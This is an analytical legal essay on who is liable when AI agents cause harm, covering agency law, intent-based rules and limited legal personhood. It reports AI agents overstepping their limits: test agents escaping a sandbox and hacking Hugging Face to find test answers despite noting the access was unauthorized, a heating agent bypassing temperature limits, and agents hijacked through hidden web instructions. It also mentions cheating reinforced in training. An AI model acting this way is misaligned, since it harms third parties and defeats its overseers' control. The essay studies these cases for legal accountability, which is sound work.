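But that law may not help much with an AI agent's mistakes. A transfer generally does not count as unauthorised if the customer gave the person who made it access to the account and had not told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. An AI agent is not a person, but if it is merely the customer's instrument, then the customer made the transfer, which leaves the customer no better off. The clause may therefore take little protection away from customers. A criminal hijacking the agent is a harder case, because the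 customer never gave the criminal access to anything.

A clause between customer and bank also doesn't determine who finally bears the loss. If an AI agent pays a plumber $3,300 for a $300 job, under these terms the customer can't make the bank refund the difference, but can usually recover it from the plumber as money paid by mistake. If the plumber has disappeared, the customer can pursue only the company that sold the agent.

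## Does agency law make the deployer answer for unexpected harm?

At present, agency law generally does not make the deployer answer for unexpected harm. If courts extended employers' vicarious liability to AI agents, the neighbour with the ruined piano could claim from the landlord without proving that he was careless. She needs such a rule because he probably wasn't careless. The law of agency and employment was written for people. Many scholars think it can still help with AI agents, but they disagree about how, and about which company would be treated as the employer.

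### Software cannot consent

American lawyers usually start from the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency, published in 2006. Under its definition, a legal agent must be a legal person who consents to act under the principal's control. In a comment, the Institute says that a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent, and that at present programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

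*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) points out two weaknesses in that comment. The words "at present" leave room for a different rule as technology changes, and the Institute cited only one article in support, ignoring earlier work that argued the opposite. Some scholars would apply agency law directly when a business uses software as it would use a person. Matthew Scherer, for example, argues that agency law already accounts for agents who use discretion and sometimes go against their instructions. Others, such as Shawn Bayern, think this would complicate the law for no benefit.

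The consent problem is hard to solve. An AI agent will readily say it agrees to act for the landlord, but this would not create a duty to him, because only a legal person can owe one. According to Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026), Adrian McCullagh of the University of Queensland makes the same point about property, trusts and duties of loyalty, and concludes that "AI agent" is a technological label and not a legal description.

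This matters less to the neighbour than it might seem, because she wants to sue the landlord, not his software. A court or legislature could borrow the rule that makes employers liable for their employees without adopting agency law's requirements about consent. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, borrow less from agency law. They treat it as a list of problems for engineers to solve, such as how to limit what an agent may do, and warn against equating software with a human agent.

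### How an employer's liability works

To make an employer pay for an employee's act, the victim usually has to show three things:

- **A wrong.** The employee did something for which the victim could have sued the employee, such as driving carelessly.
- **Control.** The employer had the right to direct how the employee did the work. A company is generally not liable for the carelessness of an independent contractor, such as a plumbing firm that it calls in for the day.
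- **A link with the work.** The employee was acting within the scope of the employment, which covers the job itself and conduct closely connected with it.

Software cannot commit a wrong in the ordinary sense, because it owes nobody a duty of care. But a court could ask whether a human caretaker who did the same thing would have been careless. A caretaker who overrode the minimum temperature on a freezing night plainly would have been. This test works less well for wrongs that require a mental state, such as fraud.

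The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* reports that Cullen O'Keefe and several co-authors would impose legal duties on AI agents without necessarily making them legal persons. An agent that broke such a duty would have committed something like a wrong, and the law could hold its deployer liable for it.

The philosopher Matthew Oliver, whom Kolt quotes, objects that the control requirement makes a principal less likely to be liable the more autonomous its agent is, so deployers could avoid liability by failing to control their AI agents. Delvaux's 2016 draft for the European Parliament had the same flaw. But the Restatement requires only that an employer have the right to control the work, whether or not it uses that right. A landlord who could have required the heating agent to ask before using new settings has that right even if he never opens the app.

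A more serious difficulty is that several companies share control of the agent. The landlord sets the goal and the minimum temperature, but the seller and the model's developer largely determine how the agent pursues the goal. Either of them can change its behaviour overnight, which someone other than the employer can seldom do with a human employee.

### Reaching the goal by a forbidden route

Many worrying cases involve an AI agent that does its job in a way nobody allowed. Desai and Riedl give the example of a chess program whose programmer gave it only one goal, to win. If it can act beyond the board, it may pursue that goal by distracting its opponent, making illegal moves or taking over extra computing power.

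Simon Chesterman, another scholar whom Kolt quotes, thinks agency law stops being useful at this point, because a principal is not liable for acts beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority. That is broadly true of contracts, but an employer's liability for accidents has never depended on permission. A delivery company can be liable for a crash its driver causes by running a red light, even though it never authorised him to run it. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company*, an English case from 1862, a bus driver pulled across the road to block a rival company's bus and overturned it. His employer had given him printed instructions not to obstruct other buses, but it was still liable because he had done it to further the company's business.

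By that standard, the heating agent was at work when it used the maintenance mode, because it was saving the landlord money, which is what he bought it to do.

The limits of an AI agent's work are harder to define. Under the Restatement, employees act outside the scope of employment when they pursue an independent course of conduct not intended to serve any purpose of the employer. The UK Supreme Court reached a similar result in 2020, holding that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not vicariously liable to staff whose payroll data a colleague had leaked out of spite. Judges have traditionally called such conduct a frolic. Margaret Jane Radin wrote in 2000 that, outside science fiction, a computer would not "embark on a frolic of its own". Kolt replies that such remarks predate today's AI agents, and cites limited but growing evidence that some of these agents pursue something like self-interest.

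A test based on purposes therefore frees the deployer from liability in some of the most alarming cases. It also requires a court to decide what a piece of software intends.

Some American courts ask instead whether the harm is typical of the employer's activity. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken sailor returning to his Coast Guard ship, which was being repaired in a dry dock, opened the dock's valves, and the ship slid off its blocks. His act did not serve the government, but the government had to pay because sailors going to and from a ship will predictably do some damage. Judge Henry Friendly distinguished this test from negligence, because a long-running activity can be expected to cause some harm even when everyone takes reasonable precautions.

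That idea suits AI agents rather well. Kolt doubts whether the law should limit liability to foreseeable harm when AI agents behave so unpredictably. Under Friendly's approach, the neighbour would have to show only that working around limits is a typical risk of running AI agents, even if no one could have foreseen the use of the maintenance mode. There is now plenty of evidence that it is a typical risk.

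The table compares both tests with a strict version of the instrument view, under which everything the AI agent does counts as the landlord's own act.

| What the heating agent does | Purpose test | Typical-risk test | Strict instrument view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the maintenance mode to get around the minimum temperature | The landlord pays | The landlord pays | The landlord pays |
| Reports a false gas leak, so that the supplier cuts off the whole building and the bill falls to zero | The landlord pays | The landlord probably pays, since an AI agent has already sent a false report to the police | The landlord pays |
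| Mines cryptocurrency on the building's computers, for no purpose of his, and starts a fire | The landlord does not pay | It depends on how common such behaviour is | The landlord pays |

The last column is less certain than it looks, because legislatures and courts have attributed a machine's acts to its user mainly for contracts and statements. When an ordinary tool does physical damage, judges usually ask whether the user was careless. If the blade of a well-maintained saw snaps without warning and injures a passer-by, the person using the saw is not normally liable. A judge who called the heating agent the landlord's instrument might therefore hold him liable for everything it did, or might require the neighbour to prove negligence, and the Restatement's comment does not settle which.

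### The surgical robot

In its 2019 report, the EU's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies rejected electronic personality but proposed extending vicarious liability to machines. Its argument, which it called functional equivalence, was that someone who hands work to an autonomous machine benefits in the same way as someone who hands it to a human helper, and should be liable to the same extent.

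Its example is a hospital that uses an AI-driven surgical robot. The hospital takes every possible precaution, but the robot malfunctions in a way nobody could have foreseen and injures a patient. The group wanted the hospital to be liable "in any case".

That is too strong, because the group also wanted liability for machines to match each country's existing rules for human helpers, which differ a great deal. In some countries, an employer is liable whenever the helper acted under its direction and for its benefit. In Germany, an employer can escape this kind of liability by proving that it chose and supervised the helper with care. Austrian law is narrower still in many cases, holding the employer liable only if the helper was unfit for the task or the employer knew the helper was dangerous.

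A patient may avoid these limits by relying on a contract with the hospital, but the neighbour has no contract with the landlord. Under the group's proposal, a careful landlord in Germany would owe her nothing, just as if a well-chosen caretaker had let the pipes freeze.

The group also discussed at length what counts as bad performance by a machine, but reached no final conclusion. It found it most convincing to hold machines to the standard for human helpers until they become better than people at preventing harm. After that, a court would compare the machine with similar technology on the market. The group did not want the law to discourage people from using machines that are safer than humans.

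Suppose a surgeon would make a 6 cm cut for a certain operation, and the best robot on the market would make a 3 cm cut. If the hospital's robot makes a 12 cm cut, it has done worse than both, and the hospital pays. If it makes a 4 cm cut, it has done better than the surgeon but worse than the best robot. The group would then ask whether the hospital should have bought a better robot, just as a court might ask whether it should have bought a better X-ray machine.

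But that is a question about the hospital's own care. Once machines outperform people, this form of vicarious liability partly turns back into fault liability, and a hospital that made a reasonable purchase owes nothing for the 4 cm cut. The patient has little reason to complain, because a surgeon would have done worse. The result is harder to defend when a heating agent floods a flat in a way no careful caretaker would. Such a flood should not be excused merely because all heating agents share the same weakness.

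### When the software company is the legal agent

In *Mobley v. Workday*, the plaintiff avoided the problem of consent by arguing that the legal agent was Workday, not its software. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied.

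Mobley sued Workday in a federal court in California in 2023, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability. Workday was not the employer he had applied to, but the federal statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents.

In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to proceed on that basis. If Mobley's allegations were true, employers had delegated to Workday the traditionally human job of deciding which candidates to reject and which to move forward. She distinguished this from software that simply applies an employer's own criteria. She also saw no good reason to treat software decision-makers differently from human ones, since doing so could severely weaken discrimination laws. But she dismissed the claims that Workday had discriminated intentionally and that it was an employment agency. In May 2025, she let Mobley pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants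 aged 40 and over. None of these rulings decided whether the software had discriminated.

The decision is compatible with the Restatement because Workday is a company and can agree to act for others. It is of limited direct use in accident cases because it depends on statutes that mention agents. Still, it shows that the more a company's software decides for its customers, the more the company itself may have to answer for those decisions.

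*Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper by Cheong and co-authors, reaches a similar conclusion for AI agents in general. They list four common misconceptions:

- that an AI agent is its user's legal agent
- that it is more loyal than a human
- that applying agency law would make it loyal
- that it owes its user the same duties as a human agent does.

They reject these mainly because several companies shape an AI agent's behaviour before the user types anything, and the developer's instructions override the user's. An AI agent cannot give one person undivided loyalty unless it ignores those companies' safeguards, and then it might also obey harmful orders.

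They then consider who the legal agent might be. If a traveller asks an airline's AI agent to book a flight for under $300, the traveller is at most a third party dealing with the airline. If a literary agency uses AI agents to pitch a new author's book to hundreds of publishers, the author is the principal and the agency is the legal agent, fully responsible for what its AI agents do. They reject treating the AI agent as a subagent, someone a legal agent appoints to help. A subagent must be personally liable to the author and put the author's interests ahead of the agency's, and software can do neither reliably.

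This way of assigning the roles would help the landlord, who would resemble a plumbing firm's customer. Customers are generally not vicariously liable for an independent contractor's carelessness. The neighbour would have to sue the heating company, which has more control over the agent and probably more money. But if the landlord had built the agent himself from a downloaded model, there would be no service provider to treat as the contractor.

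Christina Lee of the University of San Diego instead calls the developers who design and market AI agents "shadow principals". According to The Regulatory Review, Lee argues that they keep a hidden influence over AI agents but fit none of agency law's categories, so courts have no clear basis for imposing certain duties on them. For example, a developer might use instructions the customer never sees to make a shopping agent favour retailers that share their revenue with the developer. Lee would rework duties such as loyalty to account for shadow principals.

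The two proposals conflict over the shopping agent. If the company behind it is the customer's legal agent, the duty of loyalty already forbids secret commissions. If the company is a second principal, that duty does not obviously protect the customer, because legal agents owe loyalty to their principals but principals do not generally owe it to each other. The customer is therefore better off under the first view, unless the terms of service limit the duty. *Agents Aren't Agents* warns that providers often write terms that do this.

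Lee's category is more useful when the company that trained the model never deals with the customer. It might also help an injured stranger more, because principals can be vicariously liable. A court would first have to accept that the power to shape an AI agent's behaviour amounts to a right to control its work.

### Bonuses, supervision and locked doors

Employers' liability prevents accidents partly because employers can pay staff bonuses, supervise their work and dismiss those who do it badly. Kolt argues that these methods work poorly on AI agents. An AI agent does not need money or fear prison, and building one that cared about its own finances could create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to prevent. AI agents also often fail because they lack competence, not motivation. A bonus would not improve a customer service agent that gives wrong answers because it has never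 encountered a similar question.

Supervision is also difficult because AI agents can act too quickly and too often for people to follow, and their decisions may be hard to understand. A second AI agent could watch the first, but it might have the same weaknesses. Kolt concludes that liability should depend on who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. Kolt would also adapt the rule that makes principals liable for carelessly selecting, training or supervising an agent, so that it covers the companies that design and deploy AI agents.

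Desai and Riedl agree that penalties do not work on software, but are more optimistic about controlling it. Programs usually communicate through application programming interfaces (APIs), which specify what requests another system will accept. In one example, Marla asks an AI agent to buy the best record player under $500, and it finds one for $399. The purchase goes through only if the shop's and the bank's systems accept it. Marla can have her bank alert her to any payment above $250, and she can contest the charge afterwards. Desai and Riedl would also train AI agents to avoid conflicts of interest and have them explain their plans before acting.

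They criticise Kolt for neglecting third parties and offering principles too general for engineers to use. The first criticism is only partly fair. Kolt says little about third parties who make contracts with an AI agent's user, but does want AI agents to consider harm to people other than their users.

Desai and Riedl are right about control at banks and large shops, which lose money if they let bad transactions through. Their argument is weaker for systems that are open to everyone. The Philadelphia police wanted tips from the public, so their form accepted a false one. As Kolt notes, some AI agents click and type in a browser much as people do, so they can use websites that were never designed for software. In the heating case, the thermostat's interface made the maintenance mode available to anyone with access. Contesting a charge also protects only Marla, not a stranger whom her AI agent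 injures.

They disagree mostly about prevention. Desai and Riedl also do not want software to shield people from liability, but better engineering cannot determine who pays for the accidents that still happen.

Senator Mark Warner's bill, the AI AGENT Act, would require consumer-facing AI agents to keep records of what they do. According to The Regulatory Review, it would also require users' authorisation to be documented, limited in scope and revocable. Such records would make it much easier to prove that an AI agent had broken a limit, but that proof would not excuse the deployer under the reasoning in *Limpus*.

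### Hijacked agents

McCullagh argues that when an outsider takes over an AI agent, with a stolen password or hidden instructions, the developer or deployer is ordinarily liable only if its own conduct, such as poor security, contributed to the risk. Hacking also makes it harder to use res ipsa loquitur, the rule that lets courts infer negligence from the accident itself, because the rule traditionally applies when the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the harm. McCullagh thinks this leaves a gap in compensation for victims and suggests that legislatures consider strict liability or compulsory insurance, according to Legal Theory Blog.

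Vicarious liability could fill part of that gap, depending on how the outsider interfered. If a thief steals a delivery van and hits a cyclist, the delivery company is not vicariously liable, because the thief does not work for it. If a con man persuades the company's driver to unload a heavy crate in a cycle lane and a cyclist hits it, the driver is still at work. The company is therefore liable if a careful driver would not have believed the story.

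An AI agent that a criminal operates with a stolen password resembles the van. An agent that obeys a hidden instruction in a web page is more like the gullible driver, because it is still doing its own job but has trusted the wrong source. A careful caretaker would not turn off the heating in January because of an instruction on a website. If the heating agent does so, the landlord should be liable on the same terms as he would be for a caretaker who was fooled. He would still not be vicariously liable when a criminal uses a stolen password, so McCullagh's case for insurance would remain.

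### Between a person and a mere tool

Jason Allen and Florian Gamper reject both legal personality for AI and the view that AI systems are "mere tools", according to Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026). They say liability must ultimately fall on humans or existing legal persons. They would choose between fault liability, strict liability and prohibition depending on how transparent, supervised and predictable a system is.

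Desai and Riedl, by contrast, describe AI agents simply as tools. All four want people or companies to remain responsible, but their disagreement affects when a careful deployer is liable. If the law treats every AI agent as an ordinary tool, a landlord who took reasonable care owes nothing, whether his heating agent only suggests changes for him to approve or runs the whole building alone. Under a scheme like Allen and Gamper's, the law could require only reasonable care for the agent that suggests changes and impose strict liability for the one that acts alone. That would remove the incentive Oliver worried about, because a deployer could no longer reduce its liability by supervising less.

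The drawback is that it is uncertain which rule applies, because supervision comes in degrees and tends to fade as people learn to trust a system. A landlord might approve every change in the first month, glance at a weekly summary in the second and stop looking by the third. A court would have to decide when he became strictly liable, and he would need to know that before the pipes froze to buy the right insurance.

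## How do rules that require intent apply to an AI agent?

A court can judge the heating agent's conduct by asking whether a careful caretaker would have let the pipes freeze, but many other rules depend on what the actor knew or wanted. Suppose the landlord also uses an AI agent to find tenants, and it tells a couple that the flat has never had damp, although a survey in its files describes the damp in detail. Fraud requires a false statement that the speaker knows is false or makes without caring whether it is true, so a human letting agent who had read the survey and said the same thing would have committed fraud. But the landlord never opened the survey, and the AI agent is legally a thing, which cannot know anything in law. So perhaps nobody defrauded the couple, even though they relied on a false statement.

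Someone misled by an AI agent might still claim for carelessness, as Moffatt did against Air Canada. But a court may award more for fraud, and a contract term that limits liability for careless statements generally doesn't protect someone who lied.

American criminal law often distinguishes four states of mind: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. A roofer who throws a tile at his enemy acts with purpose. If he throws it into a packed street to save a trip down the ladder, he acts with knowledge, because he knows it will hit someone. If he knows that people sometimes walk past and throws it anyway, he is reckless, and if he never thinks to look, he is negligent. Fraud and hacking usually require more than negligence, but a deployer whose AI agent does something unexpected has often been negligent at most.

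### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI wanted to measure the limits of its models' hacking ability, so it ran them without some of the safeguards in its public products. It meant them to practise inside a closed environment. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the agents had got out onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion without knowing whose model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

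OpenAI published a fuller account in August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It described the agents' actions as ones "that no human directed" and included parts of the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and possibly outside the scope of its task, but that it still had a goal to reach. The agents obtained a limited amount of private data, and their efforts did not improve their scores.

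OpenAI had some warning. In late May, an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission. In early July, the company dealt with a security incident the agents had caused, but the people leading the response did not understand what the agents had been doing. The tests resumed, and the intrusion at Hugging Face began within days. OpenAI's monitoring triggered an alert on 19 July.

No criminal charges had followed by 13 October, according to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026). Two civil suits had followed by mid-November. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reported that LASST asked for an injunction barring OpenAI from knowingly causing such access again. OpenAI called the suit "completely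 without merit", according to *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued in the same court on 16 November. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI lab has found, and pointed to its published reports and strengthened safeguards.

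### What the hacking laws require

To convict someone under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main American hacking law, federal prosecutors must show that the defendant knew at the time which facts made the access unauthorised (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). This requirement protects people who enter a restricted system by accident. It also seems to protect OpenAI, since no one there is known to have been aware of the intrusion while it was happening.

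Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the long reports on the incident, they would read "like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". In that case, the company could be criminally liable as well as the employee, because American courts have long convicted companies of crimes that their staff commit on the job and for the company's benefit. But when software takes the employee's place, there is no guilty person whose crime a court could attribute to the company.

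Leonard Bailey, who used to run a cybersecurity unit at the US Department of Justice, told Johnson that he would not look to this law as it stands. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, was more optimistic. He thinks only the first company whose agents did this could plausibly say it didn't know they were capable of it.

Kajunju's argument works better for recklessness than for knowledge. A company can know that AI agents sometimes break into other people's systems without knowing that they are doing so now. This difference shrinks as the company runs more tests. If it runs 10,000 tests and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in a break-in, it can expect about ten break-ins, and the chance of none is less than 1 in 20,000. Yet a firm that digs a long enough tunnel can be almost as sure that one of its workers will die, and courts don't treat the death as a knowing killing. They ask whether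 the firm took proper precautions.

LASST relies on a California hacking law that also requires knowledge. That law lets the owner of the affected computers sue. LASST doesn't own them, so it sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, arguing that breaking the hacking law was an unlawful business practice. It alleges both that the agents "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face and that people at OpenAI caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". If the court finds the first allegation sufficient, software can supply the knowledge that the statute requires. The second allegation is more conventional but harder to prove. Wilful blindness means believing that something is probably true and deliberately avoiding finding out. OpenAI says its staff failed to connect what one team had seen with what another was dealing with, which is closer to negligence.

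LASST also cites California's rule that defendants can't argue that an AI acted autonomously. But this rule only takes a defence away from OpenAI, and LASST still has to prove that somebody knew.

### Judging conduct instead of intent

The most direct solution is to stop asking about intent, as Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They compare AI programs to agents that intend nothing but create risks for other people. *The Phantom Agent*, by Gervais and Nay, quotes them as saying that the law has two basic strategies for such cases. It can ascribe an intention to the actor, or it can apply a standard of behaviour, "usually one of reasonableness". Ayres and Balkin think that responsibility falls on the people and companies that build and use the programs, and that nobody should get a lighter duty of care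 by using an AI program in place of a human.

Under a standard of reasonableness, the agents' state of mind would be irrelevant. A court would ask whether a reasonable company would have run the tests as OpenAI did. In OpenAI's favour, it used a closed environment, and the agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw. But an agent had already reached the internet in May, and the company resumed testing with reduced safeguards. The test's 898 tasks also included 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and the company found that agents stuck on such tasks rarely gave up and sometimes tried increasingly risky strategies.

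I think OpenAI would have a weak defence for anything after May, even though the people who restarted the tests did not understand what had happened. A reasonable company makes sure that the people responsible for security are told when its testers see an agent escape.

Bonta's suit takes a similar approach. According to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026), he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices. His main claim is public nuisance, which covers unreasonable interference with rights that everyone shares, such as public safety, and generally does not require intent to harm. He also alleges that OpenAI misled people about its safety. That claim concerns statements by the company's own staff, so what the AI agents knew doesn't matter there either.

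Congress could write an objective standard into the hacking law itself. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill that would make operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The test for operators involves recklessness, while developers would be liable if they lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that their agent was capable of it (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*).

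The bill could not make OpenAI's conduct in July a crime, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. But the developer's test would have suited the case well. OpenAI knew its models might be able to hack, since it was measuring how well they could. The only serious question would have been whether its safeguards were reasonable.

One objection to objective standards is that they can punish people for what they did not know. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison under the bill, and "should have known" is a low standard for imprisonment. A small firm that adapts a downloaded model for bookkeeping might never suspect that the model can hack into a bank. Making the firm pay for the damage is much easier to justify than jailing its director.

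The other objection is that a reasonableness standard may not achieve what Ayres and Balkin want, depending on whose conduct the court examines. Suppose a careful security company hires a well-qualified tester, who deliberately breaks into the wrong client's system to finish a job. The company may be vicariously liable even though it was not careless. If an AI agent does the same thing and the court asks only whether the *company* took reasonable care, the company is not liable, so it has reduced its liability by replacing a person with software. To prevent this, the court would have to ask whether a reasonable *person* in the agent's place would have entered the system.

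### Treating the agent's conduct as intentional

Gervais and Nay would keep intent but change what it means for an AI agent. They argue that the law has always used intent for more than describing a person's state of mind. In contract law, it separates binding promises from casual talk. In criminal law, it helps decide how much someone is to blame, and elsewhere it can trigger stricter duties. Their best example is *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case in which a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court held him to the sale because the buyer could reasonably take his words and conduct seriously.

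They then separate three questions that people often run together:

- **Status.** Is the AI agent a legal person? They say no, and think it need not become one.
- **Attribution.** Which person or company answers for what it did?
- **Governance.** What should the law require of the people who build and run such systems?

Intent belongs mostly to the second question. Gervais and Nay propose a list of factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional, and the answer may differ from one rule to another. In separate experiments, they also tested whether AI agents keep pursuing a goal despite repeated setbacks and whether the agents come up with negotiating strategies that nobody programmed. Gervais and Nay consider both features legally relevant.

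The agents at Hugging Face clearly had the first feature. They pursued the same aim for days despite repeated obstacles, and at least one wrote that the access was arguably unauthorised, so if any software's conduct counts as intentional, theirs does. Under this approach, OpenAI would be responsible for a knowing intrusion, because it both built the agents and put them to work.

Gervais and Nay draw a comparison with contracts, where a shop that lets software take orders supplies the intent to be bound by deciding to deploy the software for that purpose. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's decision to deploy its agents to hack practice targets supplies an intent to hack practice targets. The comparison alone does not show that OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face.

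Courts could also take that step through company law. Because a company has no mind, they sometimes add up what its staff know. In 1987 a US appeals court upheld the Bank of New England's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals, after the jury had been told that the bank's knowledge was the sum of its employees' knowledge. Under that rule, OpenAI knew in early July both that its agents had escaped before and that it was about to test them again, even if no one person knew both facts. That is good evidence of recklessness. But nobody at OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face until 20 July, so before then its employees' combined knowledge did not include the intrusion. A court could fill that gap only by adding what the agents had written to what the employees knew.

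I think a court could acceptably attribute an agent's knowledge to its owner in a civil case but not in a criminal one. Suppose a landlord's heating agent finds a cheaper night rate in the building's energy account, guesses the manager's password and switches the tariff, noting in its log that it probably has no permission to do this. Attributing that knowledge to the landlord so that the manager can recover his costs makes the landlord pay for a risk he ran for his own benefit. Convicting him of hacking would make him a criminal for something that happened while he was asleep and that he had no particular reason to expect.

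Gervais and Nay seem to share some of this concern. In criminal law, they favour targeted use of recklessness and endangerment offences, which depend on what people did when they deployed the system. LASST's case is also less troubling than a prosecution would be, because LASST is seeking an injunction rather than punishment.

### Duties for the agent itself

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes putting legal duties on AI agents without making them legal persons. It argues that developers should design agents to obey a broad set of laws, even when the person instructing them wants those laws broken. The paper warns of AI "henchmen", agents so loyal that they would commit crimes for whoever controls them.

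A duty not to hack outsiders would have been easy to state in July. Hacking a practice target is legal with its owner's permission, but hacking Hugging Face was illegal. The agents could apparently tell the difference. OpenAI quotes one that wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm." That agent paused, but another then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

This is partly encouraging, because an agent that can recognise a legal limit can perhaps be trained to respect it. But it also shows that a duty achieves little by itself. People normally follow a duty because they care about it or fear the consequences of breaking it, and Kolt argues that penalties work poorly on AI agents. OpenAI deactivated and locked away its research model after the incident, but it did so as a precaution, and it gave up no product because the model was a prototype.

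The law must therefore place a duty on people at some point. A legislature could forbid companies to deploy agents that have not been shown to follow the law, or make a deployer liable whenever its agent breaks a duty. Under the second rule, Hugging Face could argue that the agents broke a duty not to enter its systems and that OpenAI is liable.

But if the agent's duty copies the existing hacking law, it still applies only to those who act *knowingly*, and the court must again decide what the software knew. The legislature would have to define knowledge for AI agents, perhaps by what they had recorded, or write their duties without a knowledge requirement. An agent could break a duty such as "Do not enter a system without its owner's permission" without knowing that it lacked permission. Such a strict rule would be harsh on a human who clicked the wrong link. It is less harsh on software,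 though the deployer would have to pay for innocent mistakes too.

### Tracing fault through the system

Evidence about an AI agent can also help show what people did wrong, without any claim that the agent intended anything. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose examining a system after it has done harm, using its goal-directedness as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict outcomes as a proxy for foresight, and its safety design as a proxy for the standard of care. A court would then draw a graph of how people, companies and AI systems had influenced one another, and use it to divide the blame.

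In Mukherjee and Chang's main example, a user asks an AI agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates a group of further agents that copy huge amounts of copyrighted material. The user did not ask for this and the developer did not know about it, so each can blame the software. Mukherjee and Chang call their method a "permeable" legal fiction because a court looks through the AI agent to the human choices behind it.

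The method works rather well on the Hugging Face incident:

- **Goal-directedness.** The agents did not give up on tasks they could not solve. OpenAI later found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had reinforced it. This points to the people who designed and monitored the training.
- **Prediction.** The agents wrote that their access might be unauthorised. That does not prove that anyone at OpenAI foresaw the intrusion, but it shows that a warning was sitting on the company's own computers, where better monitoring might have caught it.
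- **Safety design.** OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test. It had a reason, but the choice made the closed environment and the monitoring more important.

The method could go wrong with the second item, because a model may predict a danger that its developer could not have foreseen, especially as models become better than people at such predictions. A court that treats the model's foresight as the developer's is in effect attributing the model's knowledge to the developer, with the same risk of punishing people for what they could not know. It is fairer to use the evidence to ask a further question about the people, such as whether they could have read the agent's reasoning in time.

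The graph is also less useful when the developer, deployer and user are different parties. OpenAI was all three, so it had nobody to share the blame with. If the landlord's agent guesses a password, a court could infer a good deal from the same three features about the companies that trained and sold it, but very little about him. The court would need separate evidence of what he had asked for and seen.

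The company under suspicion holds much of this evidence. OpenAI published a good deal about the Hugging Face incident. But according to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, Bonta alleges that the company told his office of more than 80 cases in which it lost control of its agents during testing, then refused to give details of them all. He also says that it answered his subpoenas partly with "self-serving blog posts". If a state attorney general cannot easily get such records, private claimants, such as a couple with a damp flat, will have more difficulty.

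## How could an AI agent be a limited legal person?

Limited legal personhood would let someone harmed by an AI agent sue the agent itself instead of a person or company behind it. Legislatures have given legal personhood to companies, cities and at least one river, so giving it to software is less strange than it sounds. The hard part is choosing which rights and duties the agent would have, and finding the money to pay any damages it owes.

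### A bundle of capacities

Many legal scholars describe legal personhood as a bundle of capacities that the law can grant separately. A baby, for example, can own a house but cannot sell it.

Lawrence Solum applied this approach to AI in 1992, asking separately whether an AI could serve as a trustee, managing money for somebody else, and whether it could claim constitutional rights. One objection to an AI trustee is that it could not compensate the beneficiaries if it lost their money. Solum replied that it could have insurance, which is relevant to whether an AI can be a trustee but not to whether it has a right to free speech.

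In *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (2023), the legal philosopher Visa Kurki writes that an AI would mainly need the capacity to bear duties and liabilities to answer for harm, though it could be liable for damages only if it could also own property. To trade, it would need to be able to own property, hold rights under particular contracts and have the legal power to make those contracts.

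That is why the Expert Group's electronic person with only obligations would be useless. It would need other rights besides property. Suppose a legislature declares that a heating agent must pay for any flat it floods, and lets it own money to do so. If a thief could lawfully empty its account, the money might be gone when a pipe burst, so the agent needs a legal claim against the thief and a representative who can enforce it in court. It probably also needs to make contracts to buy insurance. The duty to pay therefore leads to several rights, but the agent still has no right to vote or to stay switched on.

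Schirmer (2019), in *Teilrechtsfähigkeit for Autonomous Systems*, proposes that autonomous systems have partial legal capacity (*Teilrechtsfähigkeit* in German law), a status halfway between thing and person. An unborn child in Germany already has something similar, because it can inherit if it is later born alive.

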